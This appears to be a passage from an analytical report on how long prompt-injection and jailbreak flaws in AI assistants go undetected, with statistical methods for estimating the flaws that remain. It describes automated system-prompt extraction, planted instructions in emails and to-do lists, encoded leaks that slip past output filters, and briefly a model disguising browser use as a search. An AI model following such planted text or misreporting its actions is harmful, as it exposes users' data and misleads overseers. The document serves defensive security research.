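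Attackers also learn, which has the opposite effect. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, built a program that tried to extract three secrets from a model's system prompt. It sent ten attacks per round and used the responses to write the next ten. Five defences that relied on instructions or on screening the input failed after 39, 49, 84, 247 and 277 rounds, or between 390 and 2,770 attacks. The program typically made almost no progress for many rounds, then obtained all three secrets in a single round. Estimates of the success rate based on the early rounds would therefore have been too low.

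Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for testing defences. They recommend filtering the output, because none of 15,000 attacks was scored as a success against a filter that blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt. But the scoring program looked for the same kind of text, so if the model had revealed a secret in encoded form, both the filter and the scorer could have missed it.

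We can roughly check the formula against the results from Kurakin and colleagues. The next table shows the share of scenarios expected to be broken after 320 attempts, the maximum, based on the share that the attacker broke within 150. This assumes that attempts are independent and all scenarios are equally hard. The attacking agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon in every case.

| Target | Broken within 150 attempts | Predicted within 320 | Observed within 320 |
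|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | Over 99% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 92% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 26% | 34% |

The formula is surprisingly accurate for the three weaker models, perhaps because the effects of learning and unequal difficulty roughly cancel out. It predicts too few successes for Argon, as expected if the agents were still learning at the end of the first 150 attempts. But with only 100 scenarios, chance could explain some of the gap.

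Human participants learn from each other as well. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes against most models rose in a nearly straight line with attempts, apart from some sudden jumps. The jumps for two models coincided with the discovery of a template that people could reuse elsewhere. The organisers of the spring contest similarly warned that the success rate for OpenAI's o3 might be too high because participants had practised on the other models for weeks before o3 was added.

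### Counting hours against Anthropic's classifiers

In early 2025, Anthropic ran a trial of its constitutional classifiers, separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a bug bounty that the company ran through HackerOne before the public trial. Participants received ten forbidden questions about dangerous weapons and could earn up to $15,000 for making Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer all ten in detail. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task, and nobody succeeded.

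The accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), estimates the total at 4,720 hours, or about 26 per participant, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 for the total. To check the estimate, the researchers paid participants $50 each time they reported their hours in a survey. They spent almost $3,000, so they received fewer than 60 responses. The figure on the company's page, "more than 3,000", is cautious because it is close to the bottom of the interval.

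Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public, which ran from 3 to 10 February 2025, according to The Decoder. It had eight levels, each with a different forbidden question. The system withstood attacks for five days. Anthropic reports that 339 participants had sent more than 300,000 messages by the end. Four participants passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

The two trials are compatible with a defence of roughly constant strength that a very small share of skilled people can break. The defence survived two months in the bounty and failed within a week in the later trial, but nearly twice as many people attacked it in the later trial, in about an eighth of the time. They also had two fewer questions to deal with, and the levels let them see how far they had got. In the bounty, getting nine answers out of ten earned no more credit as a universal jailbreak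 than getting none.

A later version of the classifiers went through more than 1,700 hours of red teaming. No attack got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. This is a good result, but 1,700 hours is well under half the estimated effort in the first bounty, which also ended without a universal jailbreak.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute has timed its own experts as they looked for universal jailbreaks in successive models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers tests since November 2023. The time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the government's announcement of the report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The experts still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

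*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months. Getting help with biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Models that anyone can download were 15 times easier to break than those that companies keep on their own servers.

Davies, who works at the institute, attributes the improvement to engineering effort rather than to more intelligent models. The figures support this, since scores on capability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. The gap between biology and other subjects also suggests that companies strengthened safeguards most on the subjects that worried them most. A buyer therefore can't assume that an assistant is well protected against email theft because its maker has made one kind of jailbreak slow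 to find.

These times come from a small group of experts who gain experience with each model they test. If the experts had become faster at attacking models in general, the safeguards would have improved by more than 40-fold for an attacker of fixed skill. Single measurements are also unreliable, because the time a search takes depends heavily on luck. If an expert needs seven hours on average and is equally likely to succeed at any moment, they have a 13% chance of succeeding in the first hour. A tester who saw only that quick success would greatly underestimate the model's safeguards.

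Seven hours is also only one working day. A 42-fold increase in effort might lengthen the latent period by less than a day for a popular assistant that hundreds of people attack as soon as it launches, but it could add most of a year for a product that somebody tests for an hour a month.

Hacking contests held in front of an audience are much less useful for measuring effort. Pwn2Own, which the Zero Day Initiative runs, added a category for AI software in 2025. Contestants spend weeks or months finding flaws beforehand, and nobody records that time. At the contest, they have a short slot to run a finished attack, which tests whether the attack is reliable. Many of the AI targets in 2025 were databases and programs that run models, so the contest mostly involved ordinary software bugs.

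### Difficulty or lack of attention?

If people paid to focus on finding a flaw can do so in hours, but the same flaw lasted a year in a live product, then few people must have been looking for most of that year. The clearest real-world example is the rush of reports when OpenAI opened its first bug bounty.

The same explanation probably fits much of GitLab Duo Chat's 300 days. It was not hard to make a model of that period obey planted text. In the spring 2025 contest, which began a few weeks after Legit Security's report, indirect injection worked in more than a quarter of sessions. The image route was already public, so the attack mainly needed someone with the right access who thought to combine it with planted text.

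This explanation is weaker for EchoLeak, which Aim Labs developed in stages to get past several defences. Nobody has published how many hours the work took. If it took a skilled team months, the difficulty of the attack explains a good part of the 441 days.

No trial has timed the search for a complete chain like EchoLeak in a live product, and the existing trials leave out much of the work. Participants know there is something to find, because the organisers have told them what counts as success and offered money for it. A researcher testing a new assistant doesn't know whether a week of work will produce anything, and many would stop after a day. The hours that researchers spend outside trials before giving up are not recorded anywhere.

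The targets are simpler too. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, participants could see the conversation, the exact action they had to cause and where their text would appear. A real attacker would have to discover or guess all of this, and to steal data would also need a way to send it out. The researchers therefore treat their success rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. A real attacker, however, can spread an attack over several turns, which the contest did not allow.

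Organisers also decide which flaws participants look for. If the prize is for making an agent take one forbidden action, participants have no reason to report missing entries in its audit log, which is the flaw Korman came across in Copilot.

A failed search is also hard to interpret. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) reports how one researcher, working with an AI agent, tried to extract a secret code from 363 models. They succeeded with 296, discarded 17 and left 50 unresolved. The paper does not call those 50 secure, because an untested attack might work. It also treats each success as showing only that the model put a user's request above its instructions at least once.

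A contest on finished products would be easier to compare with the dated cases. Gray Swan has started one, a three-week bounty for indirect injection against the software companies use to run their agents. Participants must get past both the model and the permissions and filters around it. If the organisers record the hours participants spend as well as their successes, the results could show how long a flaw like GitLab's takes to find.

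## What a period of testing can say about the flaws that remain

Vendors can use statistical methods to estimate what flaws remain in an assistant after testing, whether the tests found 44 flaws or none. Each method assumes that later use will resemble the tests, but attackers deliberately try to use the assistant in ways the tests didn't cover.

### When every test passes

Suppose a vendor sends an assistant 10,000 test messages and every answer is acceptable. If each message has a probability p of causing a failure, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The vendor can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%.

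That limit is a weak guarantee for a popular product, because a failure rate of 0.03% would produce 30,000 failures in 100 million uses. To lower the limit to one failure in 100 million uses, the vendor would need 300 million tests without a failure.

The rule assumes that the testers drew their messages at random from the ones users will send, and that they recognised every failure. These assumptions are reasonable for accidental failures. But a million ordinary emails might not include one worded like the email in EchoLeak, and an attacker who has such an email can send it as often as they like, however rare it is in ordinary mail.

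The rule also applies to attacks, as long as the claim is narrow. If an automated attacker fails in all 10,000 attempts, the same attacker working in the same way probably succeeds less than 0.03% of the time. The result doesn't cover a stronger attacker. Google DeepMind's agents, for example, used a newer model to break scenarios that older models couldn't.

### Hours of testing and hours of safe use

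Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether testing could ever justify the reliability that some industries demand. Civil aviation, for example, required fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. They considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for t₀ hours without failing. For that observer, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is

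R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one and a 9% chance of running another 10,000. For an even chance of running a billion hours without a failure, it must first run that long without one, which takes about 114,000 years.

Few assistants need to be as reliable as an airliner, but even a tiny failure rate matters in a popular assistant, which reaches a billion uses far sooner than an aircraft reaches a billion flight hours.

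An observer can start with a more favourable opinion, for instance because the developer's earlier products worked well, but this helps less than one might expect. If n earlier products all met their target, and the observer had no other information, the probability that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes in a row therefore give only 90%. The formula also assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. That assumption would be especially doubtful for a new model with new tools.

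A repair can also introduce a new flaw, so hours of running without a failure are weaker evidence of security once the product has changed. A vendor that replaces the model or adds a connector every few weeks may never build up a long record for any one version.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back after about twenty years and thought their basic message still held, although faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. With such tests, the doubt is instead about the test equipment and the oracle, which is whatever decides if an output is correct. For example, Deep and colleagues' scoring program could have missed a secret that the model revealed in encoded form, and running it more times would not have fixed that.

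They also objected to being cited as evidence of a fixed limit on what testing can establish. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence someone has the resources to collect.

### Why the failure rate falls slowly

Vendors normally fix the flaws they find, so a product should improve as testing goes on. *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (Brady, Anderson and Ball, 1999) explains why large programs improve so slowly.

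If each test has a small probability E of triggering a particular flaw, the flaw survives t tests with probability e^(−Et). In a program with one flaw, the expected failure rate therefore falls exponentially. A large program has many flaws, some of which are much easier to trigger than others. Testers remove the easy ones early and are left with flaws that take longer and longer to appear. Added together, the exponential curves produce a failure rate of about

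k/t,

where k is a constant. Doubling the reliability takes twice as much testing in total. An engineer named Adams had already measured this pattern in the operating systems of IBM mainframes.

After t tests, a program that started with N flaws has an expected failure rate of at most N/(et), where e ≈ 2.718. This is because a flaw with failure rate E contributes E × e^(−Et) to the expected total, and that contribution is largest when E = 1/t, where it equals 1/(et). With 100 flaws at the start and 10,000 tests, the limit is 0.37%, or one failure in 272 uses.

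The next table shows the testing of an invented program with 50 flaws, in five groups of ten. Each flaw in the first group causes a failure once every 10 hours on average, and each flaw in the other groups does so once every 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 hours, depending on the group. Testers fix each flaw the first time it causes a failure.

| Hours of testing | Flaws expected to remain | Expected failures per 1,000 hours |
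|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1,111 |
| 100 | 32.6 | 47 |
| 1,000 | 22.6 | 4.7 |
| 10,000 | 12.7 | 0.46 |

Between 100 and 10,000 hours of testing, the failure rate falls about a hundredfold, while the number of flaws falls by only 61%. Ordinary users would find the program much more reliable, but an attacker searching for flaws would still have about a dozen to find.

In real testing, reliability can improve more slowly than this. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose testers had logged 6,380 units of running time by the 40th failure and 74,364 by the 130th. Testing time had increased almost twelvefold, but the estimated time between failures had increased less than fourfold.

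The k/t law assumes that the tests are random and that their mix doesn't change. If a debugging team concentrates on one part of a program, only that part improves. Brady and colleagues observe that when a new tester takes over supposedly tested software, they often find several important bugs quite quickly. This may be why people found injections against OpenAI's Atlas browser within two days of its launch, even though the company had tested it. The researchers recommend having different testers work in parallel instead of one after another, because each then finds bugs more often.

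#### One attacker against a large test team

In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson applies the same reasoning to an attacker, Paddy, and a defender, Brian. After a year with 10 million hours of testing, Brian has found 100,000 bugs and Paddy has found one, but the probability that Brian has found Paddy's bug is only 10%. These figures imply about a million bugs in total. Brian would have to find nearly all of them to stop Paddy, who needs only one that Brian has missed.

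The 10% figure is right only if every bug is equally easy to find. If some are much easier than others, Paddy's bug is probably an easy one, so Brian is more likely to have found it already. RAND's old rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year fits Anderson's picture of many flaws and little overlap, while the duplicate reports of 2026 fit it less well.

Anderson acknowledged that his model assumes random testing and that new forms of attack matter too, according to The Register. Defenders can also block many attacks at once instead of fixing one bug at a time. If a vendor stops an assistant from loading any outside images, as GitHub did with Copilot Chat, no attack can use such images to send data out, including attacks that nobody has found yet.

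### Flaws that turned up only once

Suppose testers make 2,000 attempts to break an assistant and keep a list of the flaws they find. They find some flaws many times and 18 flaws exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next attempt will reveal a new flaw is

U = f₁/n = 18/2,000 = 0.9%,

where f₁ is the number of flaws found exactly once and n is the number of attempts.

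This works because each past attempt can be treated as if it were the next one, with the others as the record so far. Of the 2,000 attempts, 18 found something that the other 1,999 did not. If the next attempt resembles the earlier ones, it should have about the same chance of finding something new, 18 in 2,000. Since 18 is a fairly small count, chance alone could easily make the estimate too high or too low by half.

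The estimate doesn't show how many flaws remain. A 0.9% chance per attempt could come from a single flaw that one attempt in 111 would find, or from 900 flaws that each take about 100,000 attempts to find. A vendor could fix the single flaw within days of its discovery, but people would keep finding the 900 for years.

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applies this estimate from ecology to fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of inputs and monitors how the software handles them. He treats each input as an animal that a biologist has caught, and the behaviour it causes, such as the path it takes through the code, as its species. A biologist who keeps catching new species has probably missed many others. Similarly, a fuzzer that keeps reaching new paths probably hasn't explored the program fully.

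If the fuzzer hasn't found any errors, its first error would count as a new species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the chance of discovering any new species is therefore also an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes an error. For example, if a million inputs have caused no errors and 50 paths have appeared exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of this limit is 0.005%. The rule of three gives a tighter limit of 0.0003% for the same tests. In this case, Good–Turing is mainly useful for showing whether the tests are still reaching new behaviour, and so whether they are worth continuing.

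Many fuzzers create inputs by varying ones that worked before, which breaks the estimate's assumption that inputs are chosen at random. Böhme tested how much this matters by running a popular fuzzer, AFL, on six security-critical programs for a combined 8.2 months. The estimates were still reasonably accurate and improved as the fuzzer generated more inputs.

Attacks on language models are a harder case, because an attacker can suddenly learn something that changes all later attempts. Deep and colleagues' program made almost no progress for many rounds and then obtained three secrets at once. A Good–Turing estimate just before then would have been close to zero. The estimate also depends on what testers count as one flaw. If they treat every wording of the same injection as a separate species, f₁ grows and the product looks less thoroughly tested than it is.

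### Two teams and one product

When two teams test the same product separately, the overlap between their lists of flaws gives an estimate of the total. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark the fish they catch, release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Say team A finds 30 flaws, team B finds 20, and 6 flaws are on both lists. Team A found 6 of team B's 20 flaws, or 30%. If team A also found 30% of all the flaws in the product, then its 30 flaws are 30% of 100. In general,

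N ≈ n₁n₂/m = (30 × 20)/6 = 100,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each team found and m is the overlap. The two lists contain 30 + 20 − 6 = 44 different flaws, so about 56 are still unknown.

The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. With 4 shared flaws instead of 6, it is 150, and with 9 it is 67.

A larger problem is that both teams are likely to find the same easy flaws. In the next example, the product really has 240 flaws, and the teams don't communicate or copy each other.

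| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the product | 40 | 200 | 240 |
| Found by team A | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Found by team B | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Expected on both lists | 6 | 0.4 | 6.4 |

The formula gives 94 flaws in total, less than half the true number. The overlap comes almost entirely from the easy flaws, so the method badly underestimates the number of hard ones. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same effect in systems that run several independently written versions of a program for safety. An input that makes one version fail is probably difficult, so it is more likely than average to make the others fail too.

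Shared methods make the bias worse. If both teams ask the same AI model for ideas and their overlap rises from 6 flaws to 12, the estimate drops from 100 to 50. Only 12 flaws would then seem to remain undiscovered, although the product hasn't changed. If the teams instead divide the product between them, their findings overlap less and the estimate is too high.

The calculation leaves out flaws that neither team could have found. If both teams test only whether an assistant obeys planted text, their lists contain no information about flaws like the fake clicks that controlled Claude for Chrome. An attacker with a different method starts with those flaws, so when two similar teams report a large overlap, it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

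### Forecasting from the worst results

The methods so far record only whether each test succeeded or failed. With a language model, testers can often also measure how close the model came to failing, because its output is partly random and the same message can get different answers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a message's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces some unwanted behaviour. A message that failed to get forbidden information in one try may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, which is useful to know if users will send millions of similar messages.

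The researchers, most of whom worked at Anthropic, measured this probability p for each message in a small test set and converted it into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p).

They then used a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods. For many kinds of data, if S(ψ) is the share of messages that score above ψ, the highest scores approximately follow a straight line:

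log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

The researchers took the ten highest scores, plotted the log of the fraction of messages that exceed each score against the score itself, then fitted a straight line and extended it. If the line has slope a and intercept b, it predicts that one message in n will score above −(log n + b)/a. The highest score among n messages in real use should be near that value.

The next table illustrates this with invented numbers. The test set has 1,000 messages, so only the first two rows can come from measurements.

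| Share of messages | Elicitation probability that they exceed | How it is obtained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

None of the 1,000 test messages would normally produce the behaviour, but the worst of a million messages would probably produce it about one time in 15.

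The total risk can also be high when no single message is very dangerous, because small risks add up over many messages as they do over repeated attacks.

#### How well it predicted

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast what would happen in sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the actual results.

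When the new method used 900 requests to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. For the single worst request, 72% of forecasts across all settings were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

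Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other answers that would be just as harmful. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for keywords. The forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the worst request would work more than half the time.

The method also worked for behaviour nobody was trying to provoke. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet many system prompts and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. However, a model's choice between two written options may not match what it would do as an agent.

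These are good results for such a small test set, but the conditions were favourable. The deployments were simulated and at most a thousand times larger than the test sets. The test messages came from the same source as the deployment messages, and the simulated adversaries did not adapt to the model's answers. The researchers suggest further work on adaptive adversaries and on changes in the kind of message.

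### When the straight line fails

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the forecast on messages labeled "toxic" that real people had sent to chatbots. They measured the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

Part of the forecasting error is noise, which affects every model and tends to make forecasts too high. Another part comes from the pattern of the highest scores. If those scores rise faster than a straight line, the forecast is too low.

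The error that matters most for security occurs when real use includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. In an example by Schwarzer and Niekum, an agent has to cross a grid, and about 0.15% of grids contain many traps. A test set of 96 grids has an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 1,920 grids has a 94% chance of containing at least one. The line then describes only how the agent behaves on safe grids, and no one could tell from the test scores that a second kind exists.

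This may explain why the earlier results looked better. Jones and colleagues generated all the requests for a substance from a single instruction, so they were probably more alike than messages from thousands of people. For an assistant that reads email, the equivalent of a grid full of traps would be a new way of hiding instructions.

Schwarzer and Niekum changed the model instead of the forecasting method. They trained models to make the forecast accurate, which reduced its squared error by a factor of 14 in the grid and about 60 in a game in which users tried to extract a password. The worst-case risk also fell, but only because they blocked changes that would make the model riskier. Without that protection, training can make a model easier to forecast by making it fail reliably. In a version of the password game that lacked it, the forecast became more accurate while the highest probability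 of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%.

The trained models had at most 8 billion parameters, making them much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The training also needs examples of the rare inputs, so it can't prepare a model for an attack class that nobody has thought of.

### Measuring very small probabilities

Forecasts need accurate elicitation probabilities, and measuring these by repetition takes many samples. If a message produces a harmful answer one time in 10,000, then 500 samples will probably contain none. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) instead sample from an unsafe version of the model, which gives harmful answers much more often, and weight each answer by how likely the real model would be to give it. They can then estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. *Estimating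 Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes another method for individual rare events and suggests that its results could improve the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, instead estimate the probability of a rare event in steps. To estimate how often a model produces an extremely long answer, for example, they might first find the length that the longest tenth of answers exceed, then generate more prompts whose answers exceed that length, and repeat the process. If three steps each keep a tenth of the prompts, and 30 of the last 100 prompts produce answers that reach the target length, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.3, or 0.03%. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations and worked on commercial models through their normal interface.

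The result depends on where the prompts come from. Eshra and colleagues generate theirs with a mathematical procedure, and warn that the probabilities don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. A buyer could use the probabilities to compare two models on the same prompts, but not to predict how many failures customers will see.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to make tests more realistic by using old conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and replaced the last answer in each with one written by the new model. They counted how often 20 kinds of bad behaviour appeared in these answers and used the counts to predict how often each would occur after release. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the main predictions before looking at the real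 rates, although they had updated their method after the model's release.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several models, so a typical prediction for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 7 or 15. When the rate of a behaviour changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, against 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. This comparison covers only the kinds of disallowed content that both methods could measure.

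In its largest error for GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that the model would use its web browser as a calculator, while presenting this as a search, in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. Overall, the simulation's predictions were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. The simulation was more useful for behaviours whose rates had changed noticeably, which are the ones a vendor most needs to know about before release.

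Even a perfect simulation would probably miss very rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A product that handles a billion messages could therefore have almost 5,000 failures of a kind too rare to measure. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has less than a 10% chance of including it. OpenAI says red teaming is still necessary for such cases.

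The simulation is even less informative about prompt injection. Apart from a separate study of coding agents, the researchers left out business customers, coding products and conversations with attached files. Most of the flaws in Copilot, GitLab Duo Chat and Rovo depended on access to company data, source code or files.

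## Assurance before release for more capable agents

Most of the flaws in the dated cases let an attacker steal data from an assistant's user. A similar flaw in an agent that runs a company's servers or moves its money could do far more damage. Simple AI features reached users with flaws that nobody found for months, which suggests that tests before release will also miss flaws in these agents.

The argument needs four premises:

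- Vendors tested the earlier features competently before release.
- The flaws went unnoticed because they were hard to find.
- Tests have not improved enough to keep up with what agents can do.
- A flaw in an agent can cause serious harm before anyone finds it.

### How well the premises hold

Nobody outside the vendors knows how well they tested the features in the cases with known dates. GitLab probably never tested Duo Chat for the image weakness, even though it was already public and so an obvious thing to test for. A flaw that goes unnoticed because nobody tested for it is weak evidence about what testing can find.

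The evidence on how hard these flaws were to find is mixed. Attack trials suggest that people paid to look for them could have found some within hours or days, whereas EchoLeak took a skilled team several stages of work. Where a lack of attention caused the delay, a vendor can shorten it by paying for more searching. The argument is therefore weaker as a claim about what tests could find, but it is still a fair prediction of what they will find if vendors test new agents the way they tested old features.

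Models have become better at resisting planted instructions. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, cites OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. In Gray Swan's test of indirect injection, with fifteen attempts per scenario, an estimated 8.5% of attacks succeeded against that model and 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic had reported a lower rate for GPT-5.6 Sol on a similar benchmark, so the exact figures depend on the setup.

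People give more capable agents vaguer instructions, which makes attacks easier. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted users' requests by how much each left open. Some specified everything, such as a request to record a new address that the user provides. Others left out a detail, such as a request to pay a bill whose amount is in a file. The vaguest left the action open, such as a request to do everything on an online to-do list. When the agent ran on GPT-4o-mini behind a filter called PIGuard, attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the request specified everything and 54.2% of cases where it left the action open. The second figure comes from only 24 cases, but a larger set of 114 showed the same pattern, at 5.5% and 26.3%.

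If the user has told the agent to carry out whatever a page lists, an attacker's instruction can look like one more item on the list, leaving a filter for suspicious commands with nothing to catch. A more capable agent may therefore face harder conditions than a simple assistant, even if its model resists planted text better.

### Releasing in stages

One way to limit the damage from flaws that tests miss is a staged release, in which a vendor gives a product to a small group first, watches how it behaves and widens access if nothing goes wrong. The best argument for this is that outsiders often find flaws soon after they get a reason to look, as they did on the first day of OpenAI's bug bounty.

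In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of severe software flaws, only to selected partners. Lbath and colleagues found that within months, models anyone can download matched earlier closed systems at finding and confirming flaws without human help. If that pattern continues, holding a model back gives defenders only a short head start.

The vendor must also be able to withdraw an agent after release. If the agent runs on the vendor's own servers, this can be done within minutes. Installed software is harder to withdraw. According to a study that Lbath and colleagues cite, a patch can take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines. Withdrawing an agent also doesn't reverse what it has already done, such as sending an email or deleting a database.

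A less obvious weakness of staging is that a small group of users contains few people who look for flaws, so a flaw that takes 40 hours of searching to find could go unnoticed.

| Release | Users | Hours of searching per day | Days until discovery | User-days of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | 1,000,000 | 20 | 2 | 2,000,000 |
| Small group | 10,000 | 0.2 | 200 | 2,000,000 |
| Small group with paid testers | 10,000 | 4.2 | 9.5 | 95,000 |

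If searching falls in proportion to the number of users, the flaw lasts a hundred times longer and total exposure stays the same. Exposure falls only in the last row, where the vendor pays for four extra hours of searching a day. Choosing trustworthy users helps against misuse by the users themselves, but not against indirect injection, because an attacker only has to send one of them an email.

Monitoring for attacks is also difficult. Varonis found that the requests that carried data out of Copilot in the CoSnitch attack looked like ordinary requests. A staged release with poor monitoring could end with no reported problems only because nobody could detect them.

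### Better automated attackers

Other people expect pre-release testing to improve quickly because programs can now do much of the attacking. OpenAI's automated attacker found ways to attack its Atlas browser that no outsider had reported, and a vendor can run such a program continuously before launch.

AutoDojo shows how much a program can add to testing with only six rounds of revisions per target. It starts with known injections, then uses a language model to infer the likely type of defence and write new versions. The only feedback is whether each injection succeeded. On GPT-4o-mini, this raised the attack success rate from zero to 28.0% against PIGuard and from 12.6% to 33.4% against another filter, DataFilter. A vendor that tested PIGuard only with the known injections would have missed this weakness.

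The improvement was much smaller on newer models. Against PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack success rate rose from zero to 4.6%. Someone also has to define success for the program. AutoDojo checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's task, so it would not detect a gap in an audit log.

The length of a test matters as much as its method. Deep and colleagues eventually broke five defences, but none had fully failed after 25 rounds, or 250 attacks, so a vendor that stopped testing at that point might have released any of them.

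Criminals can run the same programs, and they need to succeed only once. Stronger automated attackers should shorten latent periods for the kinds of flaws they can search for, but they can't show that no flaws remain. Lbath and colleagues graded 15 proposed ways to reduce the harm from AI-assisted hacking. Established secure design practices had the best support, and measures built on language models were the least tested.

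### Keeping untrusted text away from tools

A secure design can make some planted instructions harmless even if they mislead the model. One example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the two models it uses. The privileged model receives the user's request and tool descriptions, and writes a short program that sets out the steps. The quarantined model processes untrusted text, for example to summarise it, but can't use tools. The software that runs the program tracks where each piece of data came from, and can check the data against security policies before each tool call.

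Suppose a user asks the agent to find meeting notes and email a summary to a colleague. The privileged model writes the steps, including the colleague's name, before the agent opens the notes. If an attacker has added an instruction to the notes to send a copy, the quarantined model may write a bad summary, but it can't add a second email. Text in the notes can influence which of the planned steps the program takes, but it can't create new ones. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this control-flow integrity.

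*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a common test environment for agents, while completing a similar share of tasks. Later evaluations mostly confirm the protection but find much greater drawbacks. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested CaMeL on newly generated attacks. *CapLite* (2026) and *AttriGuard* (2026) each introduced a rival defence and compared it with CaMeL, so their researchers had an interest in showing that CaMeL has large drawbacks.

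| Evaluation | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, average of five models | 12.9% | 0.2% | Tasks completed fell by 21.6 percentage points on a separate benchmark |
| *AutoDojo*, DeepSeek V4 Flash, workplace chat | 26.7% | 0% | Tasks completed fell from 95.2% to 19.0% |
| *The Devil is in the Context*, new attacks | 17.5% | 2.5% | The agent completed 27.5% of tasks |
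| *CapLite*, 15 models | Not given here | 0.14% | 93,700 tokens per task instead of 28,000 |
| *AttriGuard*, Gemini | Not given here | Not given here | 165 seconds per task instead of 11 |

A token is a word or part of a word, and vendors usually charge by the token.

CaMeL agents lose tasks mainly because the privileged model has to plan before it has seen any data. If a file requires an extra step, an ordinary agent can take that step, but a CaMeL agent can only follow its existing plan. The share of tasks lost therefore depends on the type of work. In *AutoDojo*, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 55% of travel tasks with or without CaMeL, but its success rate in workplace chat fell from 95.2% to 23.8% with CaMeL.

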